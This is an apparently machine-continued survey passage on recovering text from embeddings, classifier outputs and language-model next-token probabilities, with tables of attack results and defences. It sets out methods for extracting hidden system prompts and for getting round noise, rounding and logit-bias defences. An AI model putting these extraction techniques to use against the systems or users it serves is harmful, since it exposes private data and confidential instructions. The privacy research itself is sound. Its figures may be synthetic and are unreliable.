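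Increasing the number of corrections from 20 to 50 barely raised the share of exact matches, but adding beam search more than doubled it. So without beam search, the model had been failing on texts whose embeddings contained enough information to identify them. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the released model in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and got 94.0% with beam search.

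Morris and colleagues also attacked text-embedding-ada-002, a model that OpenAI offers only through an API. They trained one set of networks on web passages of up to 32 tokens and another on passages of up to 128.

| Average length | Base model (BLEU / exact) | 50 corrections (BLEU / exact) | With beam search (BLEU / exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.8 tokens | 26.2 / 0.0% | 62.3 / 14.8% | 83.4 / 60.9% |
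| 80.9 tokens | 17.0 / 0.6% | 44.4 / 3.4% | 55.0 / 8.0% |

Exact recovery fell from 60.9% to 8.0% on the longer texts, partly because they have more tokens to get wrong and partly because individual tokens were harder to recover. If each token had the same chance of being right at both lengths, independently of the others, about 28% of the longer texts would have been recovered exactly.

The longer texts' embeddings may still have contained the information needed to recover them. The original text always has a cosine of 1 with its own embedding, so a search that ends on a text with a lower cosine has missed at least one better answer. The final guesses for the longer texts averaged 0.99, so many of these failures were due to the search. Exact recovery also depends on training. The networks for the shorter texts were never released, and when Seputis and colleagues used the 128-token networks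 on 32-token passages, they recovered only 4.8% exactly.

Scores also fell with length on other kinds of text. For Quora questions, which average 16 tokens, BLEU was 95.5 and the method recovered two thirds of them exactly. For news articles cut to 128 tokens, BLEU was only 14.5, but token F1 was 51.5, so an attacker would still learn roughly what each article was about.

Across 1,000 reconstructions, Morris and colleagues found hardly any with a high cosine similarity and a low BLEU score. They take this as a sign that a method that gets closer to the target embedding will also get closer to the original text. This holds for the texts their corrector writes, which are a small and unusually coherent subset of all possible texts.

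### Names in clinical notes

Morris and colleagues used hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a research database, as an example of sensitive data. The real names had been removed, so they used a version with invented names inserted. They cut each note to 32 tokens, kept only notes containing a name, and embedded them with GTR.

| Method | First names | Last names | Full names | Whole note exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
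| Base model | 40.0% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Vec2Text | 94.2% | 95.3% | 89.2% | 26.0% |

Both methods started from the same embeddings, but the base model, which relied more on its prior, missed nearly nine in ten full names. Comparing guesses with the embedding raised the recovery of full names to 89.2%, which is strong evidence that the embeddings held the names. The method also recovered names much better than whole notes, which is notable because the notes' abbreviations and punctuation make them look little like text from Wikipedia.

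Vec2Text's errors reflect its prior toward plausible text. It reconstructed the name "Rhona Arntson" in one note as "Rhona Arpson", getting the beginning and end of the surname right and filling the middle so that it still looks like a surname. The same reconstruction has "intubated orally" for "orally intubated", which doesn't change the medical meaning. A reader without the original would have no reason to trust one phrase less than the other. Re-embedding should have given "Arntson" a slightly higher score than "Arpson", but only if the corrector had proposed it.

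The method also recovered common medical words such as "arrived" and "transferred" more reliably than specific terms such as "hypoxic". Either a prior learned from general text or an embedding that keeps common words better would produce that pattern, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Adding noise

If exact recovery depends on small differences between vectors, the owner of a database might blur those differences as a defence. Morris and colleagues tested this defence by adding Gaussian noise to every number in the GTR embeddings. They varied the noise's standard deviation, λ, and ran ten corrections on each noisy embedding. They measured search quality by NDCG@10, which is 1 when the top ten results are the best possible ones in the best order.

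| λ | Search quality (NDCG@10) | BLEU of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives the noise level for the 10% drop in BLEU as 10⁻¹, but it should be 10⁻³, because search no longer works at all at 10⁻¹.

At λ = 0.01, the noise looks like a nearly ideal defence. Search still works because it compares vectors along particular directions, while random noise spreads over all 768 dimensions. The noise vector typically has a length of about 0.28 (0.01 × √768), but its component along any one direction is only about 0.01.

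The corrector has no such protection. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.918 between noisy and clean GTR embeddings. The base model's guesses had a similarity of 0.91 to the target, so the noise moves the target about as far as a typical first guess is from it. Because the corrector was trained only on clean vectors, it treats this shift as errors in the text. If the embedding service also adds fresh noise to each guess, the difference between the two vectors includes the noise from both, with a combined length of about 0.39.

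This shows that the decoder is fragile. Whether the information in the embedding is equally fragile is a separate matter, and a short calculation suggests that it isn't. Suppose the attacker can embed guesses without noise, as anyone can who downloads GTR. Let *L* be the length of the clean embedding and *c* the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a wrong guess and the right text. If the attacker scores each text by the dot product of its normalised embedding with the noisy target, the right text leads by *L*(1 − *c*) on average. The noise changes this lead by a random amount with standard deviation λ√(2 − 2*c*). Dividing one by the other gives a lead of

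(*L*/λ) × √((1 − *c*)/2)

standard deviations. The similarity that Wang and colleagues measured implies that *L* is about 0.64. With λ = 0.01, the right text then leads a guess at *c* = 0.91 by 13.6 standard deviations and one at 0.99 by 4.5. Noise would reverse the second result about three times in a million. At *c* = 0.999 the lead is only 1.4 standard deviations, and the wrong guess wins about one time in 13. So the noise hides the finest distinctions, such as some commas, while leaving enough to reject most guesses with substantial errors. An attacker would still have to find the right text in order to score it.

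The effect of rounding is another reason to suspect the decoder. Seputis and colleagues rounded each number in the GTR embeddings to 8 bits, and on one collection of documents BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0 while search quality stayed the same. The rounded vectors still have 6,144 bits, nearly 13 times what it takes to write down 32 tokens, so a lack of space can't explain the drop. Images could still be reconstructed from AlexNet's FC6 features even after each feature was rounded to a single bit.

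In August 2026, Wang and colleagues tried training on noisy embeddings. Their setting is harder for the attacker, who gets noisy vectors even for their own texts. They used GTR with λ = 0.01 and evaluated on texts of up to 32 tokens.

| Decoder | Vectors it was tested on | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text trained on clean vectors | Noisy | 13.5 |
| Vec2Text trained on noisy vectors | Noisy | 19.2 |
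| Vec2Text with a denoising network | Noisy | 48.8 |
| Vec2Text trained on clean vectors | Clean | 62.5 |

Simply training on noisy vectors helped little. The large gain came from a separate network that estimates the clean vector and passes it to the decoder. Wang and colleagues trained this network without any clean vectors, using a statistical formula that gives a denoiser's expected error from noisy data alone if the noise is Gaussian and its size is known. They then trained the network further together with the decoder.

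Before that joint training, the denoiser had raised the average similarity to the clean embedding only from 0.918 to 0.932, yet BLEU was already 36.2. The denoiser can't have added information about the particular text, because of the data processing inequality. It used what it had learned about where embeddings usually lie to put the existing information into a form the decoder could use, much as Song and Raghunathan's linear map did for BERT.

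The noise lowered BLEU by 49 points, and the denoiser recovered 35 of them, so most of the fragility in this experiment came from the decoder. The noise may have destroyed the detail behind the other 14 points, or a better decoder might still recover it. Doubling the noise to 0.02 lowered BLEU only to 39.7, even though Wang and colleagues had trained the system for noise of 0.01.

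## Embedding inversion with general language priors, 2025 and 2026

Vec2Text needs a separate pair of networks for each embedding model. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained it for three models, which took 32 to 62 hours per model on five GPUs. These networks learn, among other things, which texts are likely, and any general language model has already learned that. From 2025, several groups tried to use this prior to avoid some or all of the training.

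### Letting a general language model propose the text

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) kept Vec2Text's goal of finding a text whose embedding has the highest possible cosine similarity with the target, but dropped its trained networks. Its method, ZSinvert, builds text from left to right. Suppose it has 30 unfinished texts. A general language model supplies the 30 most likely next tokens for each one, which gives 900 candidates. ZSinvert embeds them all and keeps the 30 closest to the target, using the language model's probabilities only to choose which tokens to test.

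An unfinished text is hard to compare with the embedding of a complete one. The original may start with "The German", but "glass artist" is probably closer to the target embedding, so the search tends to put the most informative words first. ZSinvert refines the result in further passes and then runs a correction model, which receives only text, not the embedding. The correction raises token F1 but lowers the cosine similarity. Mahendran and Vedaldi found a similar trade-off in 2014, when a stronger smoothness penalty made the pictures easier to recognise but raised the feature error.

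One pass of ZSinvert over a 32-token text takes about 28,000 embeddings, compared with 3,200 for Vec2Text at its widest beam. But Vec2Text also needs about ten million embeddings for training, one for each of five million passages and one for a first guess at each passage. With one pass per text, ZSinvert therefore needs fewer embeddings in total for up to about 400 texts. Each refinement pass lowers that number.

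ZSinvert is better at recovering what a text is about than its exact wording. It can return a text only if each token is among the 30 that the language model ranks highest at that point. If each token independently had a 95% chance of meeting this condition, a single pass could recover at most 19% of 32-token texts exactly, however good the embedding. Unusual surnames and reference numbers are the most likely to be lost.

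### Translating one model's vectors into another's

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, still trained a decoder, but only one. It learned to write text from the embeddings of the attacker's own encoder, using 150,000 web texts. To attack another model, they need some leaked pairs of text and vector. Let the rows of *E*ᵥ be the leaked vectors and the rows of *E*ₐ the attacker's embeddings of the same texts. Least squares gives the matrix *W* that minimises

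‖*E*ᵥ*W* − *E*ₐ‖²

and the decoder then receives *zW* for each stolen vector *z*.

Chen and colleagues scored the results with *ROUGE-L*, which finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The earlier sentences about the nurse and the doctor share seven of their nine words in this way, for a score of 78 out of 100. With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored 41 on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The decoder scored 54 on the attacker's own embeddings and 7 on random vectors. Vec2Text, trained on 1,000 pairs, stayed below 20.

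Chen and colleagues also describe a single leaked pair as enough for a partly successful attack, with a score of about 10. That is hard to accept. If the pair is (*v*, *a*), the standard least-squares solution gives

*zW* = (*z*·*v* / ‖*v*‖²) *a*

so every stolen vector becomes a multiple of the same vector *a*. At most one number in the decoder's input depends on the text it should recover, and nearly all of the score must come from the prior.

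Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, needed neither a trained decoder nor leaked pairs. Like ZSinvert, their method extends a set of texts token by token, but it sends only some of the candidates to the target model. It embeds all of them with a free local encoder and fits a linear map from the local vectors to those that the target model has returned so far. The map then estimates the remaining embeddings, and the program refits it after every token. Each candidate's score is

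Z(language model score) + *c* × Z(cosine similarity)

where Z rescales each quantity to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and *c* measures how accurate the map has been. This took an average of 2,180 queries per text.

On OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text had a ROUGE-L of 25.6 on both web passages and medical abstracts. ALGEN scored about 14 on both when its leaked pairs came from other kinds of text. Vec2Text scored between 8 and 9, but this comparison means little because Kim and colleagues gave it 1,000 training pairs instead of millions.

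*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares the reconstruction methods and finds that they all still require either access to the target embedding model or a set of leaked pairs.

### Filling in every position together

Xiao returned to training a decoder for each embedding model, but replaced left-to-right generation with *masked diffusion*. During training, the program hides a random share of a text's tokens, and the network learns to predict them from the visible tokens and the embedding. To invert an embedding, the network starts with all 32 positions hidden, predicts every position, and reveals the text over eight passes.

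The embedding enters through *adaptive layer normalisation*. A transformer layer normally rescales each hidden state *h* to a standard mean and variance. Here the network also computes

(1 + γ(*z*)) × norm(*h*) + β(*z*)

where γ and β are vectors calculated from the embedding *z*. The embedding can therefore influence every position in every layer.

This lets the third word depend on the twentieth, which a left-to-right decoder would not yet have written. But eight passes over 32 positions reveal about four tokens at a time, and the network predicts those four separately, which can bring back the problem of "the nurse called the nurse".

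Xiao's main reported result is a token accuracy of 81.3% for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, an open model from Alibaba. According to the revised paper, this was measured during training, not on new texts. A network in training usually sees part of the true text as well, so accuracy is probably lower when the whole text is hidden. Even at 81.3% accuracy, and assuming independent errors, only about one 32-token text in 750 would be recovered exactly.

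The paper's abstract also claims inversion without access to the embedding model. Xiao's own summary clarifies that the attacker queries the model to create training data, two million texts in this case, but not during the inversion, so the finished text is never checked against the vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.87, compared with 0.91 for Vec2Text's uncorrected first guesses on a different embedding model.

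### What a stronger prior does to pictures and to text

Image inversion had also moved from hand-written priors to learned ones, first with the discriminator of 2016 and later with large pretrained generators. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) trains a mapping from face recognition embeddings to the input of a diffusion model that can already generate a face with a given identity. ALGEN's linear map serves the same purpose for text. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes a method even closer to the image search, Text Revealer, which uses gradients to adjust the hidden states of GPT-2 until a text classifier gives the resulting text a chosen label.

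A smoothness penalty holds no information about particular objects, so if a flamingo appeared in a 2014 reconstruction, it came from the features. A language model, however, can write a fluent sentence about a flamingo without any embedding. When Xiao ran the diffusion model without an embedding, the text was fluent, but only 2.1% of its tokens were right. This baseline indicates that the prior alone recovers almost nothing and that fluent English is not evidence of a good reconstruction.

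Wrong details are harder to spot among correct ones. One of Kim and colleagues' test passages describes BACnet as a communication protocol used mainly in building automation and heating. Zero2Text recovered the name, the purpose and the industry, but added that BACnet is the most widely used protocol in that industry, a claim that is not in the passage. A reader with only the reconstruction could easily mistake this claim for part of the stolen document.

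Re-embedding limits such inventions only to the extent that the search gets close to the target. For text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text's reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7, which texts making many different claims could reach. Its score also directly favors likely wording, as the penalty λR(*x*) favored likely images, so it can rank a plausible false statement above a true but less likely one. ZSinvert avoids this problem during its search, where it ranks candidates by similarity alone, but not in its final correction step.

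### Length and subject matter

The best evidence on longer texts still comes from Vec2Text. Seputis and colleagues reran the released networks in 2025 and confirmed the main results on text similar to their training data. On 32-token Wikipedia passages, 50 corrections without beam search recovered 59.1% exactly, compared with the 40.6% that Morris and colleagues had reported. Results were less consistent on collections unlike the training data. The table gives BLEU scores for ada-002 with 50 corrections and beam search, from networks trained on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages.

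| Collection | Average tokens | Morris and colleagues | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Tweets | 24 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| MS MARCO (as in training) | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Climate-Fever (encyclopedia text) | 73 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| BioASQ (biomedical abstracts) | 127 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| News articles | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

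The original experiment logs suggest two reasons for the gaps. Morris and colleagues may have used several versions of the networks, and they tested on as few as 90 texts from some collections, while the replication always used 200.

The MS MARCO and Climate-Fever texts are nearly the same length, and the two datasets' scores in the replication differ by only three points, although just one was in the training data. Length seems to matter more than subject here. At around 128 tokens, an attacker gets a rough idea of the text, with a token F1 of 36 for news in the replication.

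Short texts aren't always easy to invert, though. The same networks scored 95 on questions of 16 tokens but 43 on MS MARCO passages cut to 32 tokens. Seputis and colleagues have no clear explanation. The gap may arise because the questions are complete, whereas the shortened passages break off mid-sentence. Such breaks would have been rare in training, because the average training passage was well under the 128-token limit.

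They also tried passwords from a 2015 leak, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture. The ada-002 networks recovered 36% of the passwords rated easy, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, such as "5V7bWkzQxNAPVBzI". The GTR networks recovered none. Some easy passwords are common enough to guess, but evidently even a password that a language model would never generate can sometimes be recovered from its embedding.

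Elaasar and Lopes compared two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base. They held length nearly constant by using texts of 60 to 80 characters, 800 of each kind. They trained Vec2Text on MS MARCO and ran it with five correction steps and no beam search. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

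| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrases of those instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

Current commercial embeddings leak short texts, even to a light version of a 2023 attack. Among texts of nearly the same length, recovery varied up to fivefold with the kind of text. The health-related texts are prompts that contain words like "symptom", not patient records, and many may follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a prior would help most to recover. Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how much of the text a decoder could guess without the vector, so the 47.4% doesn't measure leakage from the embedding alone.

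The differences between columns are better evidence, since the texts and the training collection were the same. They still aren't enough to rank the models reliably, because each result comes from a single training run, and the first-guess network for OpenAI's model was trained for four times as many steps as the one for GTR.

The results on code partly support Cursor's belief that reversing its vectors would be difficult, though networks trained on web prose recovered one snippet in ten exactly.

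Whether general priors extend the leak to long documents is open. Zero2Text's output stopped at 32 tokens, the length at which Xiao also worked.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Many published defences, including rounding, have been tested only against attackers who did not adapt to them. Across the five collections that Seputis and colleagues tried, rounding GTR embeddings to 8 bits lowered BLEU from 36–63 to 16–27. They note that an attacker could train on rounded embeddings, but they did not test this. More simply, an attacker who knows the rounding rule can apply it to the embedding of every guess. Because rounding is deterministic, the right text will then match the target exactly again.

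Random noise is harder to overcome. At the level that nearly stopped the original Vec2Text, Wang and colleagues' denoising network had already restored most of the lost BLEU. The same noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, only lowered ALGEN's ROUGE-L on ada-002 from 38.2 to 35.6, presumably because ALGEN never relied on the fine differences that the noise hides. Raising the standard deviation to 0.05 cut the score to 20.6, but it also cut the accuracy of a classifier that used the embeddings from 74.5% to 49.5%. The protection may also depend on the encoder. Chen, Lent and Bjerva (2024), in *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models*, found that noise protects multilingual embeddings less well than monolingual ones.

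Another defense is to scramble the vectors, for instance by putting their numbers in a secret order. Reordering is a linear operation, so ALGEN's map can largely undo it, and ROUGE-L fell only to 33.9. But ALGEN needs leaked texts paired with their scrambled vectors. An attacker who has only stolen scrambled vectors and can query only the public model could not compare guesses with the target, so scrambling would stop ZSinvert and Zero2Text.

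*Local differential privacy* adds noise that provably limits how well anyone can tell which of two texts a vector came from, and a smaller budget ε sets a tighter limit. With this defence, ALGEN's ROUGE-L on ada-002 was between 10.9 and 13.1. Chen and colleagues' own baseline of random vectors scored 12.4, so the attack had in effect failed. They nevertheless conclude that no defence they tried was effective, because ALGEN kept more than a quarter of its score even under this one.

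They also report that classifiers kept nearly their full accuracy at ε = 12, which would make this an excellent defence. That figure needs checking, because one of the two mechanisms they tested, the planar Laplace mechanism, normally adds a random vector with an average length of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of dimensions. For ada-002, which has 1,536 dimensions, the noise at ε = 12 would average 128 times the length of the embedding, and it is hard to see how a classifier could stay accurate.

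Kim and colleagues tested the same mechanism against Zero2Text with much larger privacy budgets, which add much less noise. At ε/*d* = 1, the noise is about as long as the embedding, yet ROUGE-L on medical abstracts fell only from 25.6 to 22.9. With noise four times as long, it was 13.8, still above the 9.7 for random vectors. Zero2Text works despite this noise without a denoiser because it compares the noisy target with clean embeddings of its guesses, as in the earlier calculation for GTR. Kim and colleagues didn't report how well search works at these noise levels, so their results don't show whether any of these levels would be a practical defence.

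*Eguard* instead aims to reduce the mutual information between text and embedding, *I*(*X*; *Z*), which bounds what any decoder can recover. A true reduction would hold against attackers who adapt. But a defender can only estimate mutual information, usually with another trained network, and an estimate that is too low would make the embedding look safer than it is.

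## From class probabilities to next-token probabilities

A text embedding has to summarise its input, so one would expect it to retain some of the text. An image classifier's final output only has to rank the right class first, and a language model's only has to predict the next token, so either could discard nearly everything else about the input. Dosovitskiy and Brox found in 2015 that AlexNet's output retains much more information about the image than its class, and in 2023 other researchers cited their work when they set out to recover prompts from next-token probabilities.

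### Where the detail lies in a classifier's output

Let *sᵢ* be AlexNet's score for class *i*. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, whose logarithms are

log *pᵢ* = *sᵢ* − log Σ exp(*sⱼ*)

The last term is the same for every class, so the log-probabilities preserve all the differences between scores, even for very unlikely classes. For example, scores of 10, 5 and 0 give probabilities of about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. Lowering the last score from 0 to −2 hardly changes the other two probabilities, but it lowers the logarithm of the third by 2.

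Dosovitskiy and Brox tested which scores mattered for their reconstructions of the red, green and blue apples. They gave the decoder all 1,000 scores, then only the five largest with the rest set to zero, and then all except the five largest. The quality of the picture depended mostly on the 995 lower scores. They connected this with "dark knowledge", the idea that the small probabilities of the wrong classes carry more information than the prediction. A green apple, for instance, might get a slightly higher score for "tennis ball" than a red one.

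The comparison is uneven because it sets five scores against 995. The decoder was also never trained on vectors with 995 zeros, which may explain part of its failure on the top five. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by training their face decoder on incomplete scores, and it could then reconstruct faces from a few of the highest. The first decoder's success without the top five is more convincing, because it shows that the small scores are enough for a rough picture.

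### Sharper pictures from the same scores

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, obtained much sharper pictures from class scores. They adapted BigGAN, a network that generates realistic photographs of a requested class. In place of the class, their generator receives all the scores *z*, along with 120 random numbers. A discriminator rates each image *x* by

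*w*·Ψ(*x*) + (*Wz*)·Ψ(*x*)

where Ψ(*x*) is a vector of image features and training sets Ψ, *w* and *W*. The first term rates how realistic the image looks, and the second how well it fits the scores. The generator learns only to raise this rating, without a pixel or perceptual loss.

For comparison, Teterwak and colleagues retrained Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 method on the scores of the same classifier, a *robust* ResNet-152 trained to resist small image changes designed to fool it. Four people compared 64 pairs of reconstructions with the originals and judged the new method's closer 87.5% of the time. Both methods used the same scores, so the improvement came entirely from the new generator and its training. Teterwak and colleagues concluded that earlier reconstructions had been poor because the decoders were weak, not because the scores lacked the information.

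That is probably right in part, but a generator can also add convincing detail. When Teterwak and colleagues put reconstructions of correctly classified images back through the robust classifier, only 54% got the same class as the original. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's searches, the figure had been above 80% for most layers of AlexNet. The networks differ, but the newer reconstructions evidently often had the wrong scores even when they looked good.

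The random numbers let the generator draw several pictures from one set of scores. These pictures varied mostly in pose, size and position, and animals often faced the other way. Teterwak and colleagues treat what varied as information the classifier had discarded. This is plausible for mirroring, because the classifiers' training included mirrored images. But the generator may have missed a faint trace of position in the scores, as the 2014 searches probably did.

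Comparisons between classifiers are more informative. With the same inversion method, people preferred reconstructions from the robust ResNet-152 to those from an ordinary one 76.5% of the time. Adding a constant to all of the robust model's scores also changed the picture's contrast and sharpness. The softmax removes any such constant, so the probabilities lack this information, and Dosovitskiy and Brox's remark that scores and probabilities are equivalent is only nearly true.

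Generators have improved since then. In *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*, Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026) steer a pretrained diffusion model towards images that match a given set of 1,000 ImageNet scores. They describe the result as one sample from the classifier's pre-images, which need not match the original image pixel by pixel.

### Prompts from a single prediction

Companies often put a hidden prompt in front of their customers' text. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to recover such prompts from the probabilities a language model assigns to the next token. In their introduction, they cite Dosovitskiy and Brox's finding that a classifier's probabilities contain a surprising amount of detail about the input image, and argue that the same could plausibly hold for language models.

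Their main target was Llama 2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They took the logarithms of all 32,000 probabilities, split the list into 42 pieces and used small networks to turn each piece into a vector. A T5 model took these 42 vectors as input, as if they were tokens, and generated the prompt. They held out 1% of a collection of 2.33 million prompts for testing and trained the model on the rest.

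On the test prompts, the decoder reached a BLEU score of 59 and a token F1 of 78, and it recovered 27% of the prompts exactly. For the chat version of Llama 2, it recovered 23% exactly. Asking for the prompt worked better on the plain model, where the best hand-written request recovered 37% exactly. On the chat model, none of these requests recovered any prompt exactly, so the decoder recovered prompts from the probabilities that the model did not repeat when asked.

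The decoder's errors reflect its prior. One prompt was a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in 1937, the year *Of Mice and Men* came out. The decoder reconstructed it as a question about whether *The Catcher in the Rye*, published in 1951, won the Pulitzer Prize that year. It recovered the form of the question but got the book wrong, and it gave the correct year for the book it named. In a separate test with personal details inserted into prompts, it recovered 76% to 87% of countries but less than 2% of last names.

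The correction loop that made Vec2Text effective didn't help here. Morris and colleagues trained a corrector that compared the next-token probabilities for its guess with those for the hidden prompt, but BLEU was 58.7 after one correction and 56.4 after five. They suggest that the guesses used to train the corrector were too poor, since most had BLEU scores below 20, and that next-token probabilities may be harder to search than embeddings.

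They also trained decoders that saw only the *k* highest probabilities. This experiment used a million prompts of at most 16 tokens and a smaller decoder, so scores were lower than before even when the decoder saw every probability.

| Probabilities visible | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| Top 10 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| Top 100 | 8.0 | 21.5 |
| Top 1,000 | 21.4 | 39.2 |
| Top 10,000 | 30.7 | 52.0 |
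| All 32,000 | 38.5 | 60.1 |

The top 1,000 tokens hold 98% of the total probability on average, yet removing the rest cuts BLEU by almost half. This looks similar to the AlexNet result, but it is a fairer test because Morris and colleagues retrained the decoder for each *k*. The scores are identical for *k* = 1 and *k* = 10, which suggests that the decoder was relying almost entirely on its prior in both cases.

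A single small probability isn't very informative, and the small ones matter mainly because there are so many of them. When Morris and colleagues trained a decoder on the full list of next-token probabilities and then hid parts of the list from it, the largest probabilities were the most useful, and the smallest were only slightly more useful than a random selection.

### Why a few thousand probabilities are enough

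Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, showed that most of the list is redundant. A language model computes each token's score as *wᵢ*·*h*, where *h* is the last hidden state and *wᵢ* is a fixed vector for that token. Subtracting the log-probability of one reference token *r* from the others removes the softmax's constant:

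log *pᵢ* − log *pᵣ* = (*wᵢ* − *wᵣ*)·*h*

Each difference is a linear equation in the D numbers of *h*, so D independent differences determine *h* and therefore all the other probabilities. For Llama 2 7B, D is 4,096, so 4,097 log-probabilities can contain the same information as all 32,000. An attacker doesn't need to know the vectors *wᵢ*, because the differences are a linear transformation of *h* and a decoder can learn to use them. In practice, Nazir and colleagues used D + 100 randomly chosen tokens, because some tokens have nearly dependent vectors.

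In the table above, hiding all but the top 10,000 log-probabilities lowered BLEU from 38.5 to 30.7, even though those 10,000 should already determine the other 22,000. Most of that drop must come from the decoder's difficulty in using an incomplete list, or from the 16-bit precision of the numbers. But with only 100 tokens visible, there are too few equations to determine *h*.

AlexNet is different because it computes its 1,000 scores from a layer of 4,096 numbers, so a few of the scores don't determine the rest in this way. The small scores can hold detail found nowhere else in the output. In a language model, a large enough set of probabilities determines the rest, whether those probabilities are large or small.

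In principle, the full list of next-token probabilities also identifies the prompt. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) extend the injectivity proof of Nikolaou and colleagues from hidden states to output probabilities. Under the same conditions on the model's weights, two different prompts produce identical next-token distributions with probability zero. The proof does not establish how much the distributions differ, so a decoder may still fail to distinguish similar prompts.

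The compression also reduces the number of log-probabilities an attacker has to measure. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number would fall from 100,277 to about 4,600. Some companies' interfaces return only the most likely token but let customers add a bias to any token's score. An attacker can then use binary search to find the smallest bias that puts a given token in first place, which equals the gap between its log-probability and the top one. A company can block this method by removing the bias option.

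### Collecting evidence over several tokens

Shorter vectors let Nazir and colleagues give their decoder the probabilities from many successive steps as the model generated its answer. The table shows the share of prompts recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat. The text-only method is an earlier method that uses the model's answers without any probabilities.

| Method | Prompts like those in training | Code prompts | Prompts from Anthropic's chat data |
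|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, one step | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Earlier text-only method | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Nazir and colleagues, one step | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Nazir and colleagues, 16 steps | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| Nazir and colleagues, 64 steps | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

The decoder in the last row used 32 steps in training and 64 in the test. With one step, compression alone brought little or no gain, so the improvement came from the additional steps. These help partly because models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts. In one example, the word "afraid" became recoverable when the answer reached "fear". But sometimes a word became recoverable at a step where the answer contained nothing similar.

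System messages, the hidden instructions that are the most obvious target, were much harder to recover. On two collections of them, BLEU was only 7.7 and 10.8 before further training. The decoder also transferred poorly to other models. On answers from Mistral 7B, it reached a token F1 of 38, compared with 61 for the text-only method, perhaps because it had learned peculiarities of Llama 2's probabilities.

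### Prompts from text alone

An attacker with enough replies may not need the probabilities. Hu and colleagues gave a model a system prompt telling it to love a certain animal, then collected 10,000 of its replies to requests to continue a sequence of numbers. They searched for the system prompt that made those replies most probable. They first used gradient descent to find 128 vectors that could take the prompt's place. They then had the same model write these vectors out as text, rather than rounding them to the nearest tokens, and kept the sentences that best explained the replies. The resulting prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while searches that used gradients to choose individual tokens never did. The wording usually differed from the original, so the method recovers the gist of a prompt more than its text.

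*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, July 2026) works from a single answer, using an inverse language model trained to predict the previous token instead of the next one. The target model first writes a continuation of up to 256 tokens for each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the inverse model learns to predict these texts backwards. It then trains on 400 real prompts and the target's answers to them. Given a new answer in reverse order, it predicts the prompt from last token to first.

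On 100 test prompts for Qwen3-0.6B Chat, a small model from Alibaba, the method scored 63.1 on BLEU, compared with 40.6 for the best text-only competitor. The competitor was slightly ahead on ROUGE-L, 69.9 to 67.0. For Llama 2 7B Chat, which splits text into different tokens, the method's BLEU score was only 17.

Suhail and colleagues also report an "exact match" of 64.8 for the Qwen model, but this can't be taken as the share of prompts recovered in full. It therefore isn't directly comparable to the 51.1% that Nazir and colleagues achieved with probabilities. An exactly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 1, so the average token F1 can't be lower than the share of exact matches. The reported average is 63.6, which means at least one of the two scores must follow an unusual definition.

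## Exact recovery of prompts from hidden states, 2025 and 2026

Decoders trained on next-token probabilities recovered about half of ordinary prompts exactly. In 2025 two groups showed that someone with the model's hidden states and weights can recover nearly every prompt exactly, without training a decoder. One group, Nikolaou and colleagues, also proved that different prompts almost never share a hidden state.

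### Why two prompts almost never share a state

The theorem concerns the *last-token state*, the hidden state at the prompt's final position, from which the model predicts the next token. It covers decoder-only models with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. If the initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and the model is trained by gradient descent for any finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, then with probability one, no two prompts have the same last-token state.

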